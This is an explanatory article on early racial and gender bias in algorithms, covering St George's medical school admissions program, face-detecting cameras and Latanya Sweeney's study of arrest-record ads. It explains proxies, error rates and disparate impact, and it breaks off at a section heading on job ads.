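# Early cases of racial and gender bias in algorithms, and how companies and critics responded

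## What it means for an algorithm to be biased

Algorithmic bias is a systematic and unfair difference in how a computer system treats or describes groups of people. The system may sort job applications, score defendants for a judge setting bail, or detect faces with a camera. Between the 1980s and about 2020, journalists, academics and people affected by these systems documented a series of such differences by race and gender, and the companies and institutions responsible responded in very different ways.

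Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems* gave the subject much of its early vocabulary, called a system biased only if it treats some people worse both systematically and unfairly. A program that crashes on one applicant has treated that person badly, but not systematically. A program that turns down people with a long record of unpaid loans treats them worse systematically, but most people would not call that unfair. Calling a system biased therefore involves a moral judgement as well as a measurement, and people can agree on the numbers and still disagree about whether the system is biased. Statisticians use "bias" more narrowly, for an estimate that misses the true value in a consistent direction. A program that predicted with perfect accuracy which employees a sexist manager will promote would have no bias in this statistical sense, even though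 its predictions would reproduce the manager's sexism.

### Rules and examples

Programmers can write an algorithm's decision rules by hand. For example, a lender's program might refuse anyone who earns under £15,000, give other applicants ten points for each year in their current job, and approve those with at least fifty points. Anyone who can read the program can find these rules and ask who chose them.

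In machine learning, the builders use past cases to produce a system that makes predictions. They might collect 50,000 old loans, each with the facts from the application form and a note of whether the borrower repaid. These are the training data. The builders also choose a target, which is what they want the system to predict, in this case repayment. A learning procedure starts with arbitrary weights on the facts, predicts the outcomes of the old loans, measures how wrong the predictions were and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. It repeats this until further adjustment stops helping. The result is a model, which may have a dozen weights or many millions. If the model favours people who have been in their jobs a long time, that is because the pattern helped to predict the old cases, not because anyone wrote a rule favouring them. An expert can often see such patterns by reading a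 dozen weights, but when there are millions, the practical way to find out how the model treats a group is usually to run cases through it and count the results.

Bias can get in at four points:

- The past decisions in the training data may have been unfair. A firm that has mostly promoted men trains a program on its promotion records, and the program rates men higher. (Software that imitated past selectors at a London medical school, St George's, is an early instance.)
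- Some groups may be missing from the data, or nearly so. A voice assistant trained on speakers from southern England mishears Glaswegians.
- The target may be a poor match for what the users care about. A school that wants to find struggling pupils predicts whose parents will ask for extra help, and overlooks the children whose parents work nights.
- People may use the result badly. A charity builds a score to decide which tenants to offer debt advice, and a landlord uses it to decide whom to evict.

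Missing groups and skewed records call for different remedies. More data can help the voice assistant but not the firm, because ten times as many skewed promotion records would only reinforce the same pattern. A high overall score doesn't rule out a problem with missing groups, since a model can be right 98 per cent of the time and still be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 2 per cent of the test cases.

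### Why deleting a column is not enough

Removing race or gender from the data usually does not eliminate bias, because other facts act as proxies that stand in for them. A surname can indicate ethnic origin, and a postcode can indicate race where people of different races live in different neighbourhoods.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose 1,000 people, half of them women, applied to a firm in past years, and the managers hired 60 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women. On their forms, 400 of the women and 20 of the men mentioned playing netball. The managers ignored this, but because most of the players were women, the firm hired 132 of the 420 players (31 per cent) and 318 of the 580 other applicants (55 per cent). If the builders then delete the gender column and train a model on the remaining data, the learning procedure gives netball a negative weight because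 it predicts rejection. With the gender column included, netball would have added nothing to the prediction and received no weight, so deleting the column made netball a proxy for gender.

Netball is an imperfect substitute for gender, since the model penalizes the 20 men who play it and misses the 100 women who don't. But a real application form holds dozens of such clues, each weak alone, and a model can combine them to predict gender fairly well, even when gender is missing from the data and nobody has asked for a prediction.

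Removing every proxy is rarely practical either. Almost any fact about a person correlates a little with race or gender, and some of those facts matter for the decision. For example, men and women differ on average in their ability to lift 25 kilograms, but a warehouse job may require it. Someone has to decide which facts are relevant enough to keep. Deleting gender from applicants' records also leaves an employer with no direct way to check whether the program treats men and women alike.

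### Two kinds of error

Checking an algorithm for bias means counting its mistakes, and it matters which kinds are counted. For example, a lender might use a program to flag applicants who are predicted to default. This example assumes that the lender later learns whether each applicant actually defaulted. The figures below are again invented, with 100 applicants in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
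|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 80 | 80 |
| Would repay, but wrongly flagged | 4 | 12 |
| **False positive rate** | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 12 ÷ 80 = 15% |
| Would default | 20 | 20 |
| Would default, but missed | 10 | 2 |
| **False negative rate** | 10 ÷ 20 = 50% | 2 ÷ 20 = 10% |
| All errors | 14 | 14 |

The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait whom the system wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of people with the trait whom it misses. In this example, the two groups repay equally often and the program is right about 86 people in each, so a company could truthfully advertise equal accuracy. Yet a reliable borrower in group B is three times as likely to be denied a loan as one in group A, while the mistakes about group A mostly cost the lender money.

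"Positive" here means only that the system has flagged the trait it looks for. Which error does more harm depends on how the system is used. A phone that fails to recognise its owner's face has made a false negative and locks the owner out. A police search that matches an innocent person's face to a suspect's has made a false positive, which may lead to an arrest.

The false positive rate is the share of people who would repay but are flagged anyway. It is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, which is 4 in 14 for group A (29 per cent) and 12 in 30 for group B (40 per cent). Both measures are reasonable, but a system cannot always make both of them equal across the two groups. This conflict became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use.

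### Where the bias comes from, and what it does

Friedman and Nissenbaum sorted bias by its origin. Pre-existing bias exists before the system does, either in society or in the people who commission and build the system. One example is a program from the 1980s that applied the British Nationality Act of 1981. Under the Act, a man counted as the father of only his legitimate children, while a woman counted as the mother of all of hers. The program reproduced that distinction, and would have kept doing so after a change in the law until somebody changed the code.

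Technical bias arises from technical limits or from the way designers translate human concepts into a form a computer can process. Travel agents' booking screens could show only a few flights at a time, and agents tended to book from the first screen, so the rule for ranking flights largely determined which airlines got the business. The same rule might have mattered little on a long printed list. Emergent bias appears only once a system is in use, when its users or the society around them differ from what the designers expected. For example, a cash machine with written instructions may work well where most customers can read but exclude many people where they cannot.

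The scheme predates the wide use of machine learning, and learned systems blur its categories somewhat. A face recogniser trained on too few dark-skinned faces has a technical defect, but the shortage of photographs may itself reflect whom the collectors thought of as typical. The scheme is still useful for judging how much a repair can fix. An engineer can fully correct a biased ranking rule, but changing software does not remove the source of pre-existing bias. For this reason, *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* (2020), an overview that links Friedman's later work on designing for human values to the fairness debate, ends by arguing for a collective duty to remedy the social origins of bias as well as bias in software.

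In a 2017 lecture, *The Trouble with Bias*, the researcher Kate Crawford drew on work with Solon Barocas, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach to distinguish between allocative and representational harm. Allocative harm means being denied a good, such as a job or a loan, or subjected to a burden, such as an arrest. Representational harm means being demeaned, stereotyped or left out in what a system shows. Crawford criticized technical research for concentrating on allocative harm, which involves discrete decisions that can be counted, and neglecting representational harm, which is diffuse and gradual.

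Error rates measure bias better in lending than in photo labeling. For loans, they capture much of what matters. But a program that labels one photograph in a million with a racial insult has a very low error rate, even though the label still insults the person pictured.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

American employment law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and the distinction comes up repeatedly in arguments about software. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of race, sex or another protected trait, as when a manager rejects every application from a woman. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others, whatever the intention. The netball model easily fits the definition of disparate impact. It is much harder to say whether it also fits disparate treatment, since nobody programmed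 it to identify women.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, and both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. A disparate-impact claim now has three steps, which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel set out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer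 refused an equally effective alternative with less disparity.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 1978) and three other federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb for how large a disparity must be to count. They generally take it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group. For example, if an employer hires 100 of 200 male applicants (50 per cent) and 35 of 100 female applicants (35 per cent), the women's rate is only 70 per cent of the men's. The employer would have had to hire 40 women to meet the four-fifths threshold.

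The same guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. With ten male applicants and four female ones, hiring one more woman can move the ratio from 0.5 to 1, so a shortfall based on small numbers may not be meaningful. A gap that passes the four-fifths test may still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant. The guidelines also ask employers to keep records by sex, race and ethnic group, and this information is lost when those columns are deleted from the data. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discusses how these requirements may apply to hiring tools that use artificial intelligence.

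The four-fifths rule compares selection rates without accounting for whether the selections were correct. The invented lender approves 86 people in group A and 70 in group B, a ratio of 0.81, so it would just pass even though one group's false positive rate is three times the other's.

The Justice Department now rejects much of this framework. In a June 2026 opinion, its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability "without regard to an employer's likely intent" and so pressure employers to make decisions by race to keep their numbers even across groups. In its view, disparate-impact liability should apply only to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The opinion does not amend the statute or end private and state-law claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact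 Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). The National Law Review also reported that the EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The dispute matters for learned systems because a model can produce a large disparity that nobody intended. But the guidelines were in effect throughout the period of the early cases, and the four-fifths calculation remains a simple way to describe a disparity, whatever its legal force.

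### How companies respond

Institutions facing evidence of bias have fairly few ways to respond. They can deny it, disputing either that the difference exists or that it is unfair. They can also leave the product unchanged and advise customers to adapt, for example by photographing themselves in better light.

Other responses change the system. An output block stops it from giving a certain answer without changing the underlying model, so a captioning program might still associate a picture with an offensive word but never print the word. In retraining, engineers change the data or the learning procedure and build the model again. A company can also change the target, so that the school in the earlier example predicts reading difficulties instead of parents' requests. It can change how a score is used, so that the score prompts an offer of help and can no longer trigger a penalty. It can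 also withdraw the product or feature, or end one of its uses.

Even a very good change to a system affects only future applicants, so repairing the harm already done is a separate step. It means going back to people the system has refused, overcharged or insulted and offering them a new decision, compensation or an apology. A company may combine several of these responses, or move from one to another as the evidence against it grows.

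## 1979–1988: a medical school's admissions program

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. The program took points off applicants who were women or had non-European names. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act, investigated the school and published its findings in 1988. Later studies of admissions at St George's and the other British medical schools provide some evidence of what happened after the program was no longer used.

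### Copying the selection panel

St George's rejected most applicants before interview. It received about 12 applications for each of its 150 places, interviewed about a quarter of the applicants and offered places to roughly 70 per cent of those it interviewed, according to *A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988) in the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ).

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, was one of the assessors who read the forms. He wanted to reduce the work and hoped a program would also remove inconsistencies between assessors. During the 1970s he studied how he and his colleagues graded applicants, wrote a program to imitate them and kept modifying it until its grades matched theirs. In 1979 the program and the assessors both graded that year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95 per cent of the time, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*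 (2019). Lowry and Macpherson give the same figure as a correlation, which is a different measure because two sets of marks can correlate strongly even if one is consistently harsher. The school's administrators took the result as proof that the program could replace the assessors, and by 1982 it was doing all the initial selection.

The program was designed to predict the panel's grades, not which applicants would pass their exams or become good doctors, so the 1979 comparison could not have revealed prejudice in the panel. If the assessors were marking women down, a version of the program that treated women equally would have matched the panel's grades less well, and Franglen would have had a reason to change it.

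### What a surname cost

Applicants used a standard form from the Universities' Central Council on Admissions (UCCA), which then had no question about race. The program inferred race from surname and place of birth, and classified each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". It combined this classification with the other information on the form into a score that determined who got an interview. IEEE Spectrum reported that a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score, and that women lost three points on average.

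Suppose that a man called Clarke and a woman called Hussain submit equally good applications, each worth 70 points before any penalty, and that the school interviews anyone with at least 60. (Both numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the two penalties add up.) Clarke keeps his 70 points and gets an interview, but Hussain has 70 − 15 − 3 = 52 points and doesn't. She would have needed 78 points before the penalties to get one.

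Both would have got interviews if they had started with 85 points, and neither would have with 55. The penalties changed the result only for people who would otherwise have cleared the threshold by a modest margin, which helps explain how such a large deduction could alter fairly few decisions. The inquiry estimated that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year lost an interview because of their race or sex. (IEEE Spectrum puts the number of applicants at 2,500.) Sixty is only 3 per cent of 2,000, but the school interviewed only about 500 people a year. If the number of interviews was fixed, up to one in eight may have gone to somebody who would have missed out under equal treatment.

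### The complaint and the finding

Several people at St George's had a chance to stop this earlier. Some staff, worried by the lack of diversity among successful applicants, reviewed the program and noticed that it gave weight to names and places of birth. Franglen told them that these rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. The program's operator also knew and told a superior, who took no further action.

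In December 1986 two senior lecturers, the clinical pharmacologist Joe Collier and the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, took the matter to the Commission. In February 1988 it found that the school had discriminated by race and sex. The racial discrimination was direct, which in British law means treating someone worse because of race itself, much like disparate treatment in the United States. The program had to infer race from surnames, but the discrimination was still direct because it deducted points for the race it inferred.

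The psychologist Chris McManus, who studied medical admissions for many years, pointed out in *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997* (1998) that the accusation against St George's was easy to prove because the selection process existed as computer code. Investigators could read the deduction for foreign names in the program, whereas a human assessor could attribute a low mark to a weak personal statement. Bias would have been harder to prove in a system like Amazon's later hiring tool, which learned its own patterns from past applications.

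The legal scholar Edwin Eboigbe has proposed that courts separate discriminatory rules that somebody wrote into code from patterns that a system absorbed from skewed data. Eboigbe links the first to disparate treatment and the second to disparate impact, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2026). The St George's program fits both descriptions, because Franglen found the pattern in past decisions and then wrote it into the program as a rule. The distinction therefore seems less clear, at least for systems that people build by coding patterns they find in old decisions.

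### Did the program add any bias?

Lowry and Macpherson thought it important that the program had added no new prejudice and was "merely reflecting that already in the system". They inferred this from how closely its decisions matched the panel's. They were probably broadly right, because Franglen based the rules on the panel's own behaviour, but the close match doesn't prove it. If the program and the panel agreed on 95 per cent of 2,000 applicants, they still disagreed on 100, which is more than the 60 who may have lost an interview. Those disagreements would need to be compared group by group to show whether the program was harsher on minority applicants than the assessors had been.

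If the program added no bias of its own, Franglen did not invent the prejudice, and handing the forms back to the same assessors would not have solved the problem. The school would still be at fault, because Hussain would lose her interview either way and the law also prohibited discrimination by human assessors. If anything, the blame would extend to everyone whose grading Franglen had copied.

Automation also changed how the bias operated, even if the average bias stayed the same. An applicant with a foreign name might have reached a fair-minded human assessor, but the program applied its rules to everybody. It also kept applying the panel's habits from the 1970s in the 1980s, whatever the assessors of that decade might have thought, and many staff regarded it as beyond question. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of scoring systems, used St George's in *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms*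 (Cato Unbound, 2017) to argue that algorithms embed past practices and do not make decisions fair.

The school's defenders could also point out that about 12 per cent of students at St George's had non-European names, against 5 per cent at Westminster Medical School, and that its record was better than that of most London schools. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

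The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, whether for or against discrimination. A school where 30 per cent of applicants and 12 per cent of students come from minorities may be treating them much worse than a school where both figures are 5 per cent. Collier and Burke had published a survey of names at London medical schools and concluded that its results suggested discrimination. McManus later criticised such claims for comparing the students without comparing the applicants. The same objection applies to citing the 12 per cent in St George's defence. The figure shows that the school did not exclude minority students entirely, which nobody had alleged, but not whether a particular applicant lost 15 points for a surname.

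### What the school and the Commission did

St George's cooperated with the inquiry. Four days after the report came out, a minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its admissions procedures (Hansard, 1988). The Commission could have served a formal non-discrimination notice but decided not to.

The school also tried to contact people who might have suffered, and it offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. Probably many more were harmed. If up to 60 people a year lost an interview between 1982 and 1986, the total could be as high as 300. The school usually made offers to 70 per cent of the people it interviewed, so 300 interviews would have led to about 210 offers. That is an upper estimate, since applicants close to the threshold might have done worse at interview than most. Some would also have gone to other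 medical schools, and by 1988 a place at St George's would have been of little use to them.

The Commission's recommendations dealt mostly with people and procedures. Its major criticism was that many of the staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias. It therefore said that everyone who takes part in a computer-assisted selection is responsible for finding out what the program contains. It also wanted selectors to be trained about discrimination and no one to have sole responsibility for any stage.

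Its other main recommendation was to add a question about racial origin to the UCCA form. St George's had inferred race without such a question, and leaving it off the form mainly hindered anyone trying to check the results, because nobody could calculate minority applicants' success rate without knowing how many had applied. UCCA began collecting this information in the autumn of 1989, partly because of the inquiry.

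### After the program had gone

In February 1995 the BMJ published two studies of medical school admissions across Britain. The more detailed, *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* (McManus, Richards and colleagues, 1995), followed 6,901 people applying for entry in 1991 and based its main results on the 5,553 British nationals among them. After allowing for exam results, date of application and other predictors, the study found that the odds of acceptance were 1.46 times as high for white applicants as for minority applicants. At that ratio, if half of the white applicants with a given record got in, about 41 per cent of minority applicants with the same record would.

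The corresponding ratio for 1986 applicants was 2.7, which would put the minority figure at about 27 per cent. This was a considerable improvement in five years, but the study could not establish how much of it was due to the St George's inquiry.

The researchers then examined which facts about minority applicants best predicted rejection, comparing ethnic origin, surname, first language and the birthplaces of applicants, parents and grandparents. Surname was by far the best predictor, and once they took it into account, ethnic origin made no further difference. A surname has no bearing on whether someone will be a good doctor, so McManus and colleagues inferred that selectors were using names to identify ethnic origin and then discriminating. Human selectors were apparently still doing what Franglen's program had done. Applicants with non-European surnames did significantly worse at 12 of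 the 28 schools. Women were at no disadvantage overall.

The second study, *Acceptance into medical school and racial discrimination* (Esmail, Nelson and colleagues, 1995), used the new ethnic data on 1992 applicants. White applicants had only slightly better odds of getting in among those with the highest A-level scores (a ratio of 1.15), but about twice the odds among those with lower scores. The study sorted scores into just two bands and adjusted for no other factors, so some of the gap could reflect differences within the bands. McManus also objected that it counted who entered each school rather than who received an offer, and entry depends partly on where applicants choose to go.

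McManus's 1998 report, which the heads of the medical schools commissioned, gives separate figures for St George's. The 1992 figure comes from Esmail and colleagues, and the others from McManus's own analyses. A ratio above 1 means white applicants, or those with European surnames, had better odds.

| Year of entry | Odds ratio at St George's | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 1.17 | 0.78 to 1.77 |
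| 1992 | 1.85 | 1.23 to 2.83 |
| 1996 | 1.47 | 1.07 to 2.04 |
| 1997 | 1.91 | 1.29 to 2.81 |

The 1991 result is compatible with no disadvantage. The 1996 and 1997 results are harder to dismiss because both show a significant gap in the same direction, which is the pattern McManus suggested looking for at a single school. The figures start after the program was removed, so they cannot show whether removing it helped, but they do suggest that this was not enough to give minority applicants equal odds.

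McManus called this "disadvantage", meaning worse results when other measured factors were equal, and said that the 1996 and 1997 data could not prove discrimination on their own because they lacked GCSE grades, predicted A-level grades and interview results. Admissions tutors and deans raised the same objection. McManus replied that the 1991 study had included GCSE and predicted grades without much effect on its conclusions. That seems a fair answer for the national picture, but it is less certain for any single school.

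Without a program to inspect, arguments about motive also became harder to resolve. Peter Richards, who co-wrote the 1991 study and chaired the council of medical school deans, told a reporter that he thought the discrimination was unconscious (Hall 1995, *Medical schools 'favour whites'*). His team proposed hiding applicants' names from selectors until the interview stage. The admissions service could still collect ethnic data to check results, provided that it kept the data from selectors.

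Medical schools were slow to publish the results needed for that kind of check. Times Higher Education reported Esmail's later complaint that for nearly a decade almost no medical schools had published information on their admissions. The heads of the medical schools agreed to full publication only in 1998, ten years after the Commission's report.

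## 2009–2015: cameras and online advertisements

At St George's, investigators could see the deduction for a foreign name in the program's code. The people who noticed the next cases had no access to code, so they could only try a camera or website with different faces or names and compare the results.

### A webcam that followed one colleague

In December 2009 two workers in an electronics shop, Desi and Wanda, posted a YouTube video of a Hewlett-Packard (HP) computer whose webcam was supposed to pan and zoom to keep the user's face in view. The webcam followed Wanda, who is white, but stayed still for Desi, who is Black. The video soon had more than 300,000 views, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *HP's 'racist' webcam*.

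HP thanked the pair and promised to look into the problem. The company said its software used "standard algorithms" that measure the contrast between the eyes and the upper cheek and nose, and that the camera might have difficulty detecting that contrast without enough light on the front of the face. HP also referred customers to a help page on adjusting the camera.

The physics is plausible. Eyes usually sit in shadow, so a program can find a face by looking for a dark band above a brighter one. But the difference between the two depends on how much light the skin reflects. Suppose the software needs a difference of at least 8 units of brightness. In good light, a pale cheek measures 60 and the eyes above it 30, while a dark cheek measures 20 and the eyes 10. The differences are 30 and 10, so the software finds both faces. If the light falls by half, so do all the readings. The differences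 are now 15 and 5, and the software loses the darker face. (The numbers are invented.)

Two informal tests were consistent with HP's account. Consumerist's *Consumer Reports Tests "Racist" HP Webcam* reported that Consumer Reports testers found the webcam needed light from the front and that people with darker skin seemed to have to sit closer. For Laptop Mag's *HP Face Tracking Software Not Racist, Just Contrast Challenged*, a reporter tried another HP computer with two colleagues, Jeffrey Wilson, who is Black, and Dana Wollman, who is white. The software tracked all three with the camera's backlight correction at its highest setting, but lost only Wilson when the correction was off.

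The reporter concluded that the bias was a matter of lighting and not race, but all three people sat in the same room and used the same settings. Lighting explains why the failure came and went, but not why the software failed on Wilson in conditions where it still worked on the others. In the invented example, that difference depends on the threshold of 8. With a lower threshold, the software would detect more dark faces but probably also mistake more curtains and lampshades for faces, and a team that tests mostly on pale colleagues has little reason to accept those extra errors. The reporter also asked how many dark-skinned people had taken part in testing. When a reporter for TIME's *Are Face-Detection Cameras Racist?* asked HP about its testing methods, the company declined to discuss them.

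The Christian Science Monitor had urged the designers of Microsoft's Kinect, a games controller that uses cameras to follow the player's body, to learn from the HP video and make sure that it worked with all skin colours. Soon after Kinect went on sale in November 2010, the games site GameSpot reported that the controller's face-based sign-in had trouble with two dark-skinned employees, though it worked for a third. Consumer Reports then tested it with a lighter-skinned and a darker-skinned player and found that it recognised both or neither, depending on the light. Unlike Laptop Mag's result for the HP camera, this is what we would expect if lighting were the only cause, but two players are far too few to rule out a difference between skin colours.

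### Small pictures and narrow eyes

TIME tried two of Sony's Cyber-shot cameras and found that they, like HP's, tended to ignore people with dark complexions. Sony replied only that it was "not possible to track the face accurately all the time". Parts manufacturers often supply the face-detection software along with the camera components, so several brands may have sold cameras with the same flaw.

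Another cause was limited computing power. A webcam produces more detail than the software can analyse in real time, so the software shrinks each picture first. Shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and can erase the faint shadows around the eyes, which is partly why a person watching the video could easily see Desi's face when the software couldn't. Steve Russell, the founder of a face-recognition company, told TIME that diverse training photographs won't help if the system can't register those details.

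Vincent Hubert, a software engineer, raised a different objection to just adding photographs. A program that recognises 90 of 95 faces might, after training on five more, recognise those five but stop recognising three of the others. It would then recognise 92 of 100, and its success rate would fall from 95 to 92 per cent. If the five new faces were the only dark-skinned ones, the program would now recognise all of a group it had previously missed, but a company that looked only at the overall rate would reject the change.

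Shrinking also helps explain a complaint about Nikon. Joz Wang, an Asian American woman, had a Nikon camera that kept displaying the message "Did someone blink?" when her eyes were open. In a shrunken picture, an eye may span only a few pixels. Suppose that a wide-open eye measures four pixels from lid to lid, the same eye half shut measures two, and a naturally narrow eye, fully open, also measures two. If the camera displays the warning at two pixels, Wang gets it in every photograph, even with her eyes open. If it displays the warning only at one, it misses half-blinks by people with wider eyes. No threshold avoids both errors, so the designers had to choose which users would get more of them. They could have avoided this choice by keeping more detail, or perhaps by comparing each eye with the same eye a moment earlier.

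Nikon told TIME that it was working to improve the warning's accuracy, but it didn't explain how the feature worked. HP told customers how to adjust the webcam's sensitivity to backlighting. Neither company published failure counts by skin tone or ethnic group, so outsiders had no good way to judge whether later models were better.

### Google's camera and the Monk scale

In 2021 Google introduced Real Tone, a set of changes to the camera on its Pixel 6 phones. Its engineers worked with photographers known for their portraits of people of colour, added more pictures of darker-skinned people to the images they used for tuning, and changed the exposure, colour balance and face detection. Exposing a dark face properly gives the detection software more contrast, so this deals with the problem that HP had described but left its users to solve.

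In 2022 Google released the Monk Skin Tone scale, a set of ten shades developed by the sociologist Ellis Monk, for anyone to use. Many engineers had relied on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to sunlight and which makes few distinctions among darker tones. With a finer scale, testers can sort a large set of photographs by shade and count the failures in each, much as outside researchers did for commercial face software in 2018. HP's critics had only a video and a few office volunteers. The scale doesn't fix a camera, and it can mismeasure skin tone because the same cheek can look two shades darker in a badly lit photograph.

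### Names and arrest records

Bias is harder to judge in online advertising than in a webcam, because advertising systems are supposed to treat people differently. A fishing shop, for example, pays to reach anglers. Judging an advertising system therefore requires deciding which differences are acceptable and finding out who or what produces the unacceptable ones.

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), Latanya Sweeney examined the ads shown with searches for people's names. A search for her own name had brought up the ad "Latanya Sweeney, Arrested?" from Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. When she paid to see the record, it contained no arrest. Searches for three women called Jill produced neutral ads from the same company, even though its database held arrest records under their names.

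To test whether this was a pattern, Sweeney took 63 first names, mostly from earlier research on names given mainly to Black or mainly to white babies. She collected 2,184 full names of real people with those first names, from professional web pages and a people-search site. Where she found photographs, they showed a Black person for 88 per cent of the Black-associated names and a white person for 96 per cent of the white-associated names. In September and October 2012 she searched for each full name on Google.com and on Reuters.com, a news site that carried Google's ads. She cleared the browser's history each time so that earlier searches would not affect the results.

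| Instant Checkmate ads | Black-associated names | White-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters.com, all | 488 | 638 |
| Reuters.com, with "arrest" | 291 (60%) | 308 (48%) |
| Google.com, all | 366 | 66 |
| Google.com, suggesting arrest | 335 (92%) | 53 (80%) |

News reports often repeated that Black-associated names were "25% more likely" to get an arrest ad. That figure describes the ads on Reuters.com and comes from dividing 60 percent by 48 percent, a gap of about 12 percentage points. There were 599 arrest ads on Reuters.com, though Sweeney's preprint gives 544 in one place, apparently because that count omits 55 ads from a template offering "Arrest Records".

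Sweeney put the probability of a gap this large arising by chance on Reuters.com at below 0.1 per cent, and both sites' results would have failed the four-fifths rule if the ads had been hiring decisions. But her calculation treats every ad as independent, and ads for people with the same first name may have tended to get the same wording. Arrest wording appeared in 86 per cent of ads for DeShawn and 23 per cent of ads for Jill, which fits the racial pattern, but it also appeared in 81 per cent of ads for Dustin, a mostly white name, and only 25 per cent of ads for Imani, a mostly Black one. A chance result is therefore probably more likely than she calculated, though the same pattern on two sites makes the finding more convincing.

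The gap on Google was much larger when measured per name searched. Sweeney searched for 835 Black-associated names and 1,349 white-associated ones, and Google showed about 40 arrest ads per 100 Black-associated names but only 4 per 100 white-associated names. This tenfold difference is hard to interpret. Instant Checkmate might have bid on fewer white-associated names, since 16 of the 31 white-associated first names drew none of its ads on Google. Sweeney also ran some searches by hand and others with software, which might have affected the results.

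### Advertiser, platform or public

An advertiser gives Google a list of search terms, one or more versions of the ad text, and the amount it will pay for a click. Google runs an auction to choose which companies' ads to show. If an advertiser supplies several versions, Google's software first shows them equally often, then favours the ones that people click. Instant Checkmate's ads on Reuters.com used at least 18 templates, some neutral and some mentioning arrest.

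Sweeney did not establish who or what caused the pattern. Instant Checkmate might have supplied arrest texts more often for Black-associated names. Its founders denied this in a call with her in December 2012, and said they gave Google the same texts for groups of last names, not first names. But last names can also indicate race, as the St George's program had shown, so grouping by last name could still produce racial differences. Google's systems might also have introduced a difference. Sweeney wondered whether the way Google stores ads for quick delivery could favour texts it had already loaded.

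Users' clicks could also produce the gap without any decision by either company. Suppose Google starts by showing an arrest text and a neutral text 500 times each for each group of names. For Black-associated names, people click the arrest text 6 per cent of the time and the neutral text 4 per cent, giving 30 and 20 clicks. For white-associated names, the rates are 4.8 and 5.2 per cent, giving 24 and 26 clicks. If Google then divides each group's next 1,000 displays in proportion to the last round's clicks, the arrest text gets 60 per cent of displays for Black-associated names and 48 per cent for white-associated names. The figures are invented to match Sweeney's result, and the real system is more complicated. The table shows what happens if the clicking habits stay the same.

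| Round | Arrest text, Black-associated names | Arrest text, white-associated names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 69% | 46% |
| 4 | 77% | 44% |
| 11 | 98% | 31% |

The software in this example has no information about race and repeats whichever ads got clicks. At the start, the two groups of names differ by only six clicks on 500 arrest ads, but the gap in what people see keeps growing. Someone who finds a modest difference in the second round may badly underestimate how large it will become.

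Danny Sullivan, in a postscript to Search Engine Land's *Study*, argued that this would be a "conversion" bias rather than a racial bias in the algorithm, because an ad containing the word "free" would come to be shown more often in the same way. He also pointed out that nobody knew who was clicking, so Black users looking up Black friends could have produced the pattern as easily as prejudiced white employers. This is a fair warning against blaming a particular group of users, but it makes little difference to Latanya Sweeney, whose name appears beside the word "Arrested?" no matter who clicked.

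A more serious problem with the click explanation is that hardly anybody searches for a particular Latanya Farrell, so the software could not have learned much from clicks on ads for that exact name. It would have had to combine clicks on ads for many people with the same or similar first names. Sweeney could not check whether it did.

### "No racial profiling"

Google responded that its advertising service "does not conduct any racial profiling" and that advertisers choose which keywords trigger their ads. Instant Checkmate said it had never engaged in racial profiling and had "absolutely no technology in place to even connect a name with a race". MIT Technology Review's *Racism is Poisoning Online Ad Delivery, Says Harvard Professor* (2013) includes both statements.

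The denials would matter in an argument about disparate treatment. They also narrow down the cause, since if both are true, nobody set out to match arrest ads to Black-associated names. But Sweeney had measured which ads appeared, and neither company disputed her counts in these statements. A system that chose ads based on clicks could have produced her results even if both denials were true.

Google's point about keywords was also incomplete. Advertisers choose the names that trigger an ad, but Google's software chooses which text to show when they supply several. Sweeney found 228 names that had Instant Checkmate ads on both sites, and the text differed between the sites for 186 of them. Instant Checkmate's statement implied that the company, like St George's, could not check its own results by race.

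A fuller answer would have included the click counts for each ad text, a comparison by first name, and a change if the gap persisted. Sweeney argued that software that already uses context to place ads could also account for social and legal consequences. For example, it could measure the gap while the ads run and give less weight to the text that causes it. Facebook's parent company later built a similar system for housing ads, but only after the US government sued it.

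### Ads for highly paid jobs

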